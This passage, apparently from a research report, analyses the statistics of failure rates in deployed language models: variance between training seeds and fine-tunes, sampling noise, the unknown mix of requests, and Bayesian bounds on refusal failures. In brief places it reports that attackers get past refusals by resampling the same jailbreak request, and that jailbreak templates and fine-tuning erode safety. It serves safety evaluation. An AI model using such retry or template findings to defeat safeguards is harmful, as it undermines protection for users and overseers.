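It is harder to say how much of this affects the labels. At temperature 0, the labels in Larsen's study still changed between seeds on 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Some of the label changes came from the AI model that did the labelling, which gave different labels to the same text for 9 of the 154 requests on which Qwen's five answers were identical.

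In the three-level model, the numerical variation belongs in ω with the sampling, because the user can't see the server's workload, which changes from moment to moment. Conventional software has a similar problem. In the NRC draft, the Brookhaven engineers discuss failures that testers cannot reproduce from the same inputs, and think the likely explanation is some internal state the testers left out.

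### Why a repeated input is not a fresh draw

Above temperature 0, resending a request samples a new answer to the same request. Suppose the good model has just failed. It fails on a new request drawn from Q with probability 0.01%, but on the same request with probability 0.66%, because the first failure is evidence that the request was a risky kind. (The 0.66% is the average of ω² over requests, divided by θ.) At temperature 0, the model would almost certainly fail on the same request again.

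Attackers can exploit this by retrying. Of about 3,500 combinations of a model and a request, Larsen found 454 with at least one compliant answer in 20 tries. For those 454, the median expected number of tries an attacker would need was two. This median excludes combinations that never produced a compliant answer, and it pools four temperatures.

Repeats also make a test look larger than it is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into *data variance*, which comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction variance*, which comes from the model's different answers to the same question. With failures scored as 1 and everything else as 0, the split is

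$$\theta(1-\theta) = \mathrm{Var}_x[\omega] + \mathrm{E}_x[\omega(1-\omega)]$$

For the bad model in the example, the total is 0.0196, of which 0.0132 comes from the choice of requests and 0.0064 from sampling. Averaging over more answers to the same requests reduces only the sampling part.

Suppose a developer can check only 1,000 answers from the bad model, whose true failure rate is 2%. If each answer is to a different request, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 0.4 percentage points. If the developer instead samples 20 answers to each of 50 requests, the standard error is about 1.6 points. There is also a 22% chance that all 50 requests are ordinary ones, in which case the model passes all 1,000 checks. With 1,000 different requests, the chance that it passes every check is less than 1 in 500 million.

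Wang makes the same criticism of researchers who rerun a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as its error, since every rerun uses the same questions. He lists training seeds alongside sampling as a possible source of prediction noise. That suits a researcher comparing training methods, but a risk model for one deployed model has to separate variation between training seeds from variation between samples.

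### Uncertainty about the usage distribution

Input randomness has both an aleatory and an epistemic part. Which request arrives next is a matter of chance, but the mix of requests is a fact about the users that the developer may not know. A developer who is unsure whether 1% or 3% of requests are jailbreak attempts is like someone who doesn't know a coin's bias.

Reliability engineers call the usage distribution the *operational profile*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply it to trained classifiers, such as the vision system of an underwater robot, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their measure is the probability of misclassifying a random input, which is θ for one fixed classifier. They knew of only two earlier studies that explicitly used the operational profile to test machine-learning components.

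The Brookhaven engineers in the NRC draft warn that even for reactor software the profile may not be well known, and that test cases often don't represent it. They propose to build the profile from parts. For a break in a cooling pipe, a simulator would draw the size and place of the break, the state of the plant beforehand and the errors of the sensors, each from its own distribution, which somebody has to estimate. The engineers also mention a proposal from a NASA-sponsored study to correct for the gap between tests and real use with factors that experts supply, but note that such factors would be subjective.

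Suppose a developer knows that it has the good model, but thinks the share of jailbreak attempts is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. Then θ is either 0.000036 or 0.000164, which at a million uses a day means about 36 or about 164 failures a day. The average of 100 is wrong in both cases. Because all uses share the same mix, the variance formula applies again, with V now the variance of θ over the possible mixes. Here the uncertainty about the mix outweighs the chance variation from use to use after about 24,000 uses. A developer who knows neither the mix nor the kind of model should let θ vary over both.

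Developers can reduce this uncertainty by logging what users ask, without needing to observe any failures. They can also estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of request and weight the rates by the mix they expect, so that a change in the mix doesn't require new tests. The Brookhaven engineers plan something similar when they give each type of accident its own profile. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for differences between test and real queries, but not for changes over time.

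Users may also react to the model. If one attacker finds a jailbreak and posts it online, the mix of requests shifts towards those on which this particular model fails. Then Q depends on π, and the uses are no longer independent even when the model is fixed, so the variance formula understates how much failures cluster. Tests with a fixed set of queries miss this effect, and the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover only attackers who don't adapt.

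### Experiments that isolate each source

To isolate one source, a researcher varies it and holds the others fixed. This is hardest for training, because nobody can observe θ directly. If each of several models from one recipe gets n test requests, the variance of their observed failure shares is expected to be

$$V + \frac{m(1-m) - V}{n}$$

which is the earlier formula divided by n². The fraction is measurement noise. In the running example, it makes up more than a third of the observed variance with 100 requests per model, and less than 1% with 10,000.

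Giving every model the same requests helps because an unusually hard set then affects all of them. In Wang's example, two models answer the same 164 programming questions. If an analyst ignores that the questions are shared, the models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each, lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

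*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models on mathematics, reports two of the isolating experiments. Resampling fixed models with three sampling seeds gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the model and the test. Three separate training runs gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Scores from separate training runs also contain sampling noise, so with so few runs it is hard to tell whether training randomness added any variation.

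Some designs can't separate the sources of randomness. *Brittlebench* (2026) reworded benchmark questions to measure the effect of wording, but drew only one answer to each version. The paper therefore describes its estimate of that effect as an upper bound, because it may include sampling noise.

Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2023), in *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness*, trained 200 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the data. They call the spread of the predictions epistemic, which fits the fixed-draw argument. But the training data are part of the recipe, so this spread combines the effects of the data and the seed. Their aleatoric part measures how uncertain the classifiers' predictions are on average, for example when they put a loan applicant's chance of repaying near 50%. This differs from the randomness of use, because each trained classifier always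 gives the same output for the same input.

Temperature and grader are chosen by researchers, so they should not be treated as random draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates such choices from random components such as the test item and the repetition. More samples shrink the random components, but the effect of a choice shrinks only if researchers average over several designs. Otherwise, they should report it separately. Larsen's pooled figures average over four temperatures, but a service normally runs at one, so the figures at that temperature are the relevant ones for that service.

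| Source of variation | Level | When a new draw happens | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order and hardware effects in training | Run π, from S | Once per trained model | Train the same recipe several times, test every model on the same requests, and subtract the measurement noise |
| Unknown mix of requests | Q itself | No draw for each use; the mix is shared and may drift | Log real requests, and recompute θ for one model under different mixes |
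| Which request arrives | Input x, from Q | Every use | Give one model many different requests with several answers to each, and compare the averages between requests |
| Sampled answer | ω(π, x) | Every answer, including repeats | Send one model the same request many times at a fixed temperature |
| Server workload and hardware in use | ω(π, x) | Whenever conditions on the server change | Repeat one request at temperature 0, with and without calculations that ignore the batch size |
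| Labelling errors | Outside the model | Every time a grader labels an answer | Have the grader label identical answers again |

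## How much models from the same recipe differ

How much training luck matters for a deployed model depends on V, the variance of θ between models from one recipe. The invented recipe with 5% bad runs had a large V because a bad model failed 200 times as often as a good one. Only a few experiments show whether real recipes produce models that differ this much.

Models from one recipe can differ in how often they fail and in where they fail. Two models might each fail on 20 of 1,000 test requests, but if the two sets of 20 barely overlap, a tester who has found the first model's weak spots knows little about the second's. Only differences in how often models fail contribute to V.

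The two are connected, however. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proves for classifiers that V is the average covariance between a network's errors on two randomly chosen items. In the notation of the three-level model,

$$V = \mathrm{E}_{x,x'}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(\omega(\pi,x),\ \omega(\pi,x')\big)\big]$$

If being weak on one request doesn't make a run more likely to be weak on others, the random differences average out over many requests, and all runs end up with nearly the same θ. V is large when some runs are worse than others on most requests. The invented bad model, for example, did far worse on both borderline requests and jailbreak attempts.

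### Nested experiments and test noise

To find out how much each stage of training contributes to the differences between models, researchers repeat every stage. They pretrain several models from one recipe, post-train each of them several times, give every finished model the same requests, and sample several answers to each request. Statisticians call this a *nested design* because each level sits inside the one above.

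Models post-trained from the same pretraining run can differ only because of post-training and sampling, while models from different pretraining runs can also differ because of pretraining. The analyst first estimates the variance due to post-training by taking the variance between post-trainings of one run and subtracting the sampling noise. The variance between the averages of different pretraining runs comes from pretraining, plus some of the post-training variance (half of it, with two post-trainings per run). Subtracting that share gives the variance due to pretraining.

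Test noise needs a similar subtraction. The expected variance of the observed failure shares was V + (m(1 − m) − V)/n, for n requests per model. When n is large, this rearranges to

$$V \approx \text{observed variance} - \frac{m(1-m)}{n}$$

Suppose ten models from one recipe are each tested on 10,000 random requests. They fail on 2% of requests on average, and their measured failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points. Test noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so the standard deviation of their true failure rates is √(0.30² − 0.14²), or about 0.27 points. With only 1,000 requests each, test noise alone would produce 0.44 points, and a true spread of 0.27 points would be hard to detect with ten models.

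This version assumes that every model gets its own random requests. Researchers usually give all models the same ones, and the formula then subtracts too much. Imagine a test of 1,000 requests in which every model fails on the same 20 and on no others. All the models score exactly 2%, so there is no noise between them, but the formula still subtracts 0.44 points' worth. Jordan's exact estimate for a shared test is

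$$\hat V = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{n}\cdot\text{average of } p_x(1-p_x)\right)$$

where $p_x$ is the share of runs that fail on item $x$. Only items on which the runs disagree add noise. The average of $p_x(1-p_x)$ is never more than m(1 − m), and the two are equal only if all items are equally hard. The simple formula therefore works as a cautious check. A spread well above its noise figure is real, but a spread below it doesn't prove that the runs are alike.

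### Image classifiers

Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on a standard set of photographs, changing only the seed. The networks labelled 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. By the simple formula, the test noise is 0.23 points, which is more than the observed standard deviation. The exact estimate of the true standard deviation is only 0.033 points.

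Jordan checked this by splitting the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so most of their lead was luck with particular images. The errors were also nearly independent from image to image. For example, about 36.2% of the networks got one difficult image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two were unrelated, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did.

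These networks had almost exactly the same error rate but made different mistakes. If the same were true of language models, a developer could ignore training-run randomness when forecasting the number of failures, but not when predicting which requests would cause them.

Jordan also found cases where the true error rate does vary. Networks trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points. On three sets of test images that differed in kind from the training images, the variance between runs was at least six times as large as on ordinary test images. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times on one task, the true standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

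The second case matters most for safety because people trying to get around a model's refusals tend to write requests unlike those in its training data.

### Pretraining runs on ordinary tests

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested ten 7-billion-weight models that they had pretrained from different initial weights on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order. The table compares the spread in the finished models' scores with the noise that the simple formula predicts for one model's score.

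| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Noise from the simple formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
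| MMLU (general knowledge), answering with the text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In most rows the runs differ by less than the noise the simple formula predicts, much as the image classifiers did. The exception is MMLU with letter answers, where the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that is guessing may pick one letter more often than the others, and a small change in that tendency would then shift many answers together. That would produce the kind of covariance that makes V large, although Madaan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

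Other experiments found varying amounts of difference between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but were 1.6 points apart on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data was fixed. These results could all be right if a run that does well on one test does badly on another, because an average over many tests would then hide most of the variation.

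van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of one size. The individual answers were not. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5.

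Two of the 50 runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both trained models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in training error, which no other run had. In this case, at least, a developer could have looked for spikes in the training record to identify the unusual runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token, rather than the models' answers. The runs first became more alike as they all learned which words are common. They then became less alike as they learned to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not.

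Agreement also depended on the word. After training, the runs made similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare tokens, their predictions differed more than they had before training, when every model gave all tokens roughly equal probability. Rare tokens aren't the same as rare failures, but the result suggests that agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence of agreement on unusual text.

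Some researchers save compute by repeating only the end of a training run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data. The standard deviation of the three models' average scores was 0.1 points. This probably understates the difference between separate runs, because the three models share 90% of their training. It may also be a poor guide to differences in safety. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which copies of one model that differed only in the last 1% of pretraining refused differently after identical post-training.

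### Refusals in 150 models

None of the pretraining experiments above used models trained to refuse. Chang and colleagues (October 2026) ran the nested design on refusals. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They ran the same safety post-training on each model with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

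Each model answered each of 3,212 test prompts 20 times at temperature 1.0. Every prompt contained a harmful request worded to make refusal less likely. An AI grader labelled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. Chang and colleagues call the list of these rates a model's vulnerability profile, and they measured how closely two models' profiles correlate.

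With only 20 answers per prompt, the rates are noisy, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers estimated this noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. Correcting for it raised the correlation between post-trainings of the same run from 0.930 to 0.984 for the main recipe.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Correlation after removing general effects | Reliable failures that carry over |
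|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

The first column of figures shows that a new pretraining run has a much larger effect on where a model fails than a new post-training seed does. Changing the recipe as well as the run makes little further difference. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes.

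Any two models will agree to some extent, because some requests are easy to refuse and some wordings work on almost every model. Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract these general effects on 1,212 of the prompts, which reuse the same requests and wordings in many combinations. After the subtraction, two runs of one recipe correlate at only 0.421 in how they respond to particular combinations.

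The last column covers prompts on which a model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. Another run of the same recipe did the same on 60.9% of them. Complete reversals, in which one run of a recipe refused at most a tenth of the time and another at least nine-tenths, occurred on only about 2 prompts in 1,000. One model's weak spots are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to those of another run.

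The differences are consistent enough that the researchers could tell from a model's refusal rates on 50 random prompts which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from 98% of the time. They also traced part of the difference to the models' internal activity. In one recipe, they measured how strongly that activity pointed in a direction associated with refusing. Replacing one model's values with those from another run, one number per prompt, closed about half of the gap in correlation.

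The recipe mattered much more for how often models failed. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's rates over all the prompts and split the variance of these averages. The recipe accounted for 49% of it, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. As standard deviations, these came to about 3.5, 2.7 and 2.1 points, and sampling noise added only 0.15. (The figures in points use the grader's raw labels and the percentages use corrected ones, but the split is almost the same either way.)

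Together, the pretraining run and post-training seed give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points in failure rate between models from one recipe. This reflects real differences between the models. If runs differed independently from prompt to prompt, as Jordan's image classifiers did from image to image, the study's figures imply a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points over 3,212 prompts. The prompts aren't fully independent, since many share a wording, but noise could explain the whole spread only if the test were equivalent to about 25 independent prompts. More likely, some runs produce models that refuse less often in general.

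However, 3.4 points is small beside the average non-refusal rate of 52.8%. A typical model's rate was within about 7% of its recipe's average in relative terms, a far smaller difference than the 200-fold one in the invented recipe. Even so, the shared draw would soon matter, because if users sent requests like those in the test, the two terms of the variance formula would be equal after about 210 uses.

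How the variance splits between sources depends on the grader and the prompts. With a second AI grader, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. The 95% interval for the latter is 12% to 70%, so the ranking of the sources is uncertain. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the error, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. In all of these versions, though, randomness in pretraining and post-training together accounted for at least a third of the variance.

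The grader also missed many refusals. In a sample of 383 answers from the 150 models, it classed 55% as non-refusals, while researchers labelling by hand classed 30% that way. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8% but barely changed the correlations, which are what matter for where models fail. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Models post-trained from the same run still agreed more closely than models from separate runs.

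Comparing recipes using one model of each often gives the wrong order. Single models gave the opposite order to the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. Post-training the same pretraining run more times helps only a little, because the resulting models all share the random variation from that run. The standard error of a recipe's average rate is 3.44 points with one model and 2.93 with four post-trainings of one pretraining run, and further post-trainings can't bring it below 2.7. Three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, reduce it to 1.99. By the same formula, reducing it to 1 point would take 12 such runs.

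### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues' two same-seed reruns show how little the seed fixes. After the usual post-training, models from same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models from different-seed runs and 0.985 for post-trainings of one run. Sharing a seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap in correlation between different-seed runs and post-trainings of one run.

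In a separate test of 100 training steps, runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 2% of the size of the weights. After full training, about 69,000 steps, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be.

Changing the hardware wasn't the main reason the runs differed. The two reruns used the same type of GPU and the same software, and they correlated with each other at 0.851. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original, which other researchers had trained on other hardware. The difference between these correlations was too small to distinguish from zero. Two further runs shared only the initial weights or only the data order with an earlier run, and neither was more similar to that run than an entirely separate run was. On harmless prompts, the runs with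 the same seed were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

Jordan confirmed a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of an image classifier's initial weights is enough to produce the usual amount of disagreement between two training runs. Training is so sensitive to small differences that the source of the randomness hardly matters. This suggests that the ten models of Madaan and colleagues, which shared a data order, probably differed about as much as fully separate runs would.

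Post-training was much more repeatable than pretraining. When Chang and colleagues repeated it on the same pretrained model with the same seed, the two results correlated at 0.9999 after noise correction, although the weights were not identical. The average non-refusal rate moved by less than 1 point in each of the 12 repeats. An analyst should therefore count a rerun of pretraining as a new draw even if the seed is the same. Repeating only post-training with the same seed produces almost the same behavior.

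### Fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Each fine-tuning run is another random draw. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the effect on safety. They fine-tuned two models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on each of two collections of ordinary questions and answers. They used five random seeds for every combination and gave each model 440 unsafe instructions.

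In every combination, fine-tuning made the models more willing to comply, even though the researchers had used versions of the data without safety-related questions. The size of the effect depended on the seed, and in the most extreme case the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of instructions across the five seeds. For five draws from a bell curve, a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. By the simple binomial formula, test noise on 440 instructions would account for a standard deviation of about 2 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds.

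That was the worst of at least 20 settings, so a typical spread is probably smaller. Fraser and colleagues also tested one fine-tuned model five times at temperature 0.7 and saw noticeable differences between repeats, so sampling adds to the range at that temperature. At temperature 0, they attribute all remaining variation to the fine-tuning seed.

For some fine-tunes, scores across training runs may not follow a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, adapted models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 questions. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4, and the third scored 68.7. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the researchers attribute the spread to training.

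The weak run left out the final line that the question asked for in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other runs. It scored 36% on logic questions, while the others scored 54% and 56%. Elsewhere in the project, changing the seed cut one model's success on true statements from 85% to 17% without affecting the other kinds of logic question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in which answer the model tends to give when it is uncertain.

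A shift of that kind moves many answers in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over a long test as the image classifiers' scattered mistakes do. The same could plausibly happen with refusals, if randomness in training shifts how readily a model refuses borderline requests. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured accuracy and don't report how often their three models refused harmful requests.

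They describe the result as an occasional failure, in which roughly one run in three does badly. Three runs are too few to establish that rate, since one bad run out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. They also calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each, which they could not afford.

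### Model size, few runs and rare failures

The models in these studies are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, mainly because repeated training takes so much computing time. The largest model whose pretraining was repeated had 7 billion weights and no safety training, and the 150 models tested for refusals had 1 billion each. A pretraining rerun took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours of GPU time, and post-training one model took about 30 hours.

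It is also unclear how the spread changes with model size. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models ended up more alike, which suggests that the spread shrinks. But the two odd runs in PolyPythias were both at the largest size. When Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment on smaller models, the gap in correlation between one run and two was 0.20 at 150 million weights and 0.21 at 300 million, compared with 0.17 at 1 billion. The gap may be narrowing, but three sizes of small model are too few to tell what happens in models a thousand times larger.

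Few runs also give a poor estimate of the spread itself. If θ follows a bell curve across runs, the 95% interval for its standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten runs, and about 0.5 to 6 times with three. Occasional bad runs are even harder to rule out. Ten good runs are compatible with a recipe that produces a bad model up to a quarter of the time, and the invented recipe with 5% bad models would produce ten good ones about 60% of the time.

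Developers may also watch for spikes in training error, or test several post-trainings and keep the best. The models they release would then vary less than the experiments imply, at least on the failures they check for.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on rare, severe failures. All the safety experiments above measured failures that happened in a large share of tests. Suppose a recipe's models fail on average once in 10,000 uses, with a standard deviation between runs of half that rate. With about 40,000 requests per model, test noise would be as large as the true spread between runs. Cutting the noise variance to a tenth of the true variance would take 400,000 requests per model, or 4 million for ten models.

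Someone would have to label those answers, and the grader in the refusal study wrongly called about 26% of all answers non-refusals. Errors that frequent would far outnumber true cases occurring at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specified harmful output, which could avoid much of the labelling, but none of these experiments used that method to compare training runs.

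Relative differences between runs could well be larger for rare failures than for common ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs disagreed most about rare tokens, and Jordan's image classifiers varied more on unfamiliar kinds of image. Both results are indirect evidence, and neither gives a figure for how much a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would vary between two runs of the same recipe.

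## Setting a failure-rate distribution and an upper bound for one deployed model

A developer about to release a model has two kinds of evidence about its failure rate θ. Other models from the same recipe show what failure rates the recipe tends to produce, and tests of the finished weights show how this model behaves. Bayes' rule combines the two. The analyst describes θ with a *prior*, a probability distribution based on what is known before anyone tests the model. The test results then turn the prior into a *posterior*, which gives more weight to failure rates that fit the results better.

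Nuclear engineers have planned the same procedure for reactor software. In the NRC draft, the Brookhaven engineers want to base the prior on the quality of the software's development, then update it with tests that imitate real demands. They concede that there is no established way to turn a judgement of that quality into a failure probability. A neural network developer can estimate the prior more directly by running the training recipe several times and measuring how much θ varies.

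### A worked update

Suppose that models from some recipe fail on 1% of uses on average. After the analyst has removed test noise, the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 percentage points. A common choice of prior for a failure rate is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean m is a/(a + b), and its variance V is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Here m is 0.01 and V is 0.005², or 0.000025, so

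$$a + b = \frac{m(1-m)}{V} - 1 = \frac{0.0099}{0.000025} - 1 = 395$$

and a = 3.95. The beta distribution is convenient because each failed test adds 1 to a and each passed test adds 1 to b. The prior therefore counts for as much as 395 tests of the deployed model with 3.95 failures among them.

The developer runs 2,000 tests on the deployed model and sees 5 failures. The posterior has a = 8.95 and a + b = 2,395, so its mean is 0.37%. This mean is between the recipe's average of 1% and the observed 0.25%, but closer to the observed rate because the 2,000 tests outweigh the prior, which is equivalent to 395 tests. Under the posterior, θ has a 95% probability of being below about 0.60%, which is the upper bound, and a 90% probability of being between 0.19% and 0.60%.

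The analyst should report the whole posterior, because the risk model draws one failure rate θ from it for all uses of the deployed model and then picks at random which uses fail.

The result depends on how much the runs differ. The table shows the update for the same 5 failures in 2,000 tests with other values for the spread between runs. The last row uses a uniform prior instead of one based on the recipe, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

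| Standard deviation between runs | Tests the prior is worth | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2,474 | 0.66% | 0.88% |
| 0.5 points | 395 | 0.37% | 0.60% |
| 1 point | 98 | 0.29% | 0.50% |
| Recipe ignored | 2 | 0.30% | 0.52% |

When runs hardly differ, tests of other models are nearly as informative as tests of this one, so the recipe's 1% average pulls the estimate up strongly. The prior has little influence when runs differ a lot. The Brookhaven engineers suggest comparing priors in this way when it is unclear which to choose.

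If the spread were 0.2 points, as the first row assumes, 2,000 tests should produce about 20 failures, give or take 6, so 5 failures would be surprising. That result would suggest that the runs vary more than the prior assumes, or that these tests were easier than the ones on the other models. With a spread of 0.5 points, the expected number is still 20, but give or take 11, so 5 would not be surprising.

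The prior carries as much weight as a certain number of tests, and that number is almost the same as the number of uses at which the two terms of the variance formula are equal. It was about 210 for the models in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, so a developer who ran 1,000 tests on another model from such a recipe would give the recipe's average a weight of about one-sixth.

The analyst doesn't know the recipe's average failure rate or its spread exactly. If the average comes from only three runs, the variance of a new model's failure rate around it is a third larger than V, and the prior in the example counts for as much as about 296 tests instead of 395. Uncertainty about the spread is a bigger problem, since an estimate from three runs can easily be several times too small. The safest simple choice is to assume a larger spread than the runs showed, so that the result depends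 more on the tests of the deployed model.

### Detecting a bad run

A beta prior has a single hump, which suits recipes whose models are all somewhat alike but not the running example. There, 95% of runs give a good model with θ = 0.0001 and 5% give a bad one with θ = 0.02, and the main uncertainty is which kind the developer has.

Suppose the deployed model passes 200 tests without a failure. A good model would do so 98% of the time and a bad one 1.8% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is bad falls from 5% to

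$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.0176}{0.05 \times 0.0176 + 0.95 \times 0.980} \approx 0.0009$$

or about 0.1%. The chance of failure at the next use falls from about 0.0011 to about 0.00012. If instead one of the 200 tests fails, the probability of a bad model rises to about 16%, and with two failures it is about 97%.

An upper bound can be misleading for a recipe like this one. Before any tests, the 95% upper bound on θ is 0.0001, but the mean is 0.0011, eleven times the bound, because the bound leaves out the 5% of cases in which the model is bad. The 99% bound is 0.02. When a few runs might be much worse than the rest, the developer should also report the mean and a higher bound.

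If tests of a *sister model*, another model trained with the same recipe, found no problems, the deployed model's probability of being bad would stay at about 5%, because those tests are mainly evidence about the sister.

The sister model gives better evidence about the deployed model if the two share a pretraining run, as when a developer tests a near-final version and then repeats the post-training before release. Based on Chang and colleagues' figures, if two models share a pretraining run, measuring one exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the other's average non-refusal rate from about 3.4 points to about 2.7. That is a modest gain, and there is none if the second model comes from a new pretraining run.

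Sharing a pretraining run helps more in predicting where a model is weak. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 attack templates, standard wordings that an attacker wraps around a harmful request, by how well they worked on each model. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the recipe. They conclude that a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

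### Three upper bounds

Developers can easily confuse three bounds. The first is on the deployed model's failure rate, θ. The chance that the model passes all n independent tests is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when θ is about 3/n. So after n tests with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that θ is below about 3/n. The bound is 0.3% after 1,000 such tests, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

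The required bound depends on the rest of the risk model. The Brookhaven engineers consider an accident that begins about once in 1,000 years and requires software to shut down the reactor. If the software fails, the core is damaged only if the operators also fail to shut the reactor down by hand (17%) and the reactor is in an unfavourable physical state (1.4%). To keep this sequence below one in 10 million per year, the software may fail on up to 4.2% of demands, and the engineers calculate that 22 tests without a failure are enough.

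Starting from a uniform prior, those 22 tests bring the posterior mean of the failure probability below 4.2%. That mean is the right figure for the chance that the next demand fails. Someone who wants assurance about the software's long-run failure rate needs a stricter standard. By the engineers' own formula, they would need about 70 clean tests to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 4.2%.

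The second bound is on the recipe's average failure rate. Extra tests of one model can't make this bound tight, because that model may be better or worse than the recipe's average. Suppose a developer trains ten models, runs 2,000 tests on each, and finds an average failure rate of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between the models' true rates. The 95% upper bound on the recipe's average is then about 1.3%. Pooling the results as 20,000 independent tests would give 1.1%, which is too low because the tests cover only ten models. Neither figure is an upper bound for the next model from the recipe, because even if the average were exactly 1%, one model in 20 would have a rate above 1.9%.

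Reliability engineers also learn about a population of products by putting a sample of units under stress and recording when each one fails. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), such tests depend on the assumption that the units were chosen at random, or nearly so. A developer who tests one copy of a deployed model has tested them all, but together those copies count as only one unit sampled from the models the training recipe could produce.

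The third bound is on the share of training runs that produce a bad model. If a developer trains K models and all of them prove good, the 95% upper bound on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/K). The bound is 63% after three good runs, and it takes 59 good runs to lower it to 5%. Madaan and colleagues used 15,000 hours of GPU time to train each 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, 59 runs would take 885,000 hours, and the developer would still have to test every model.

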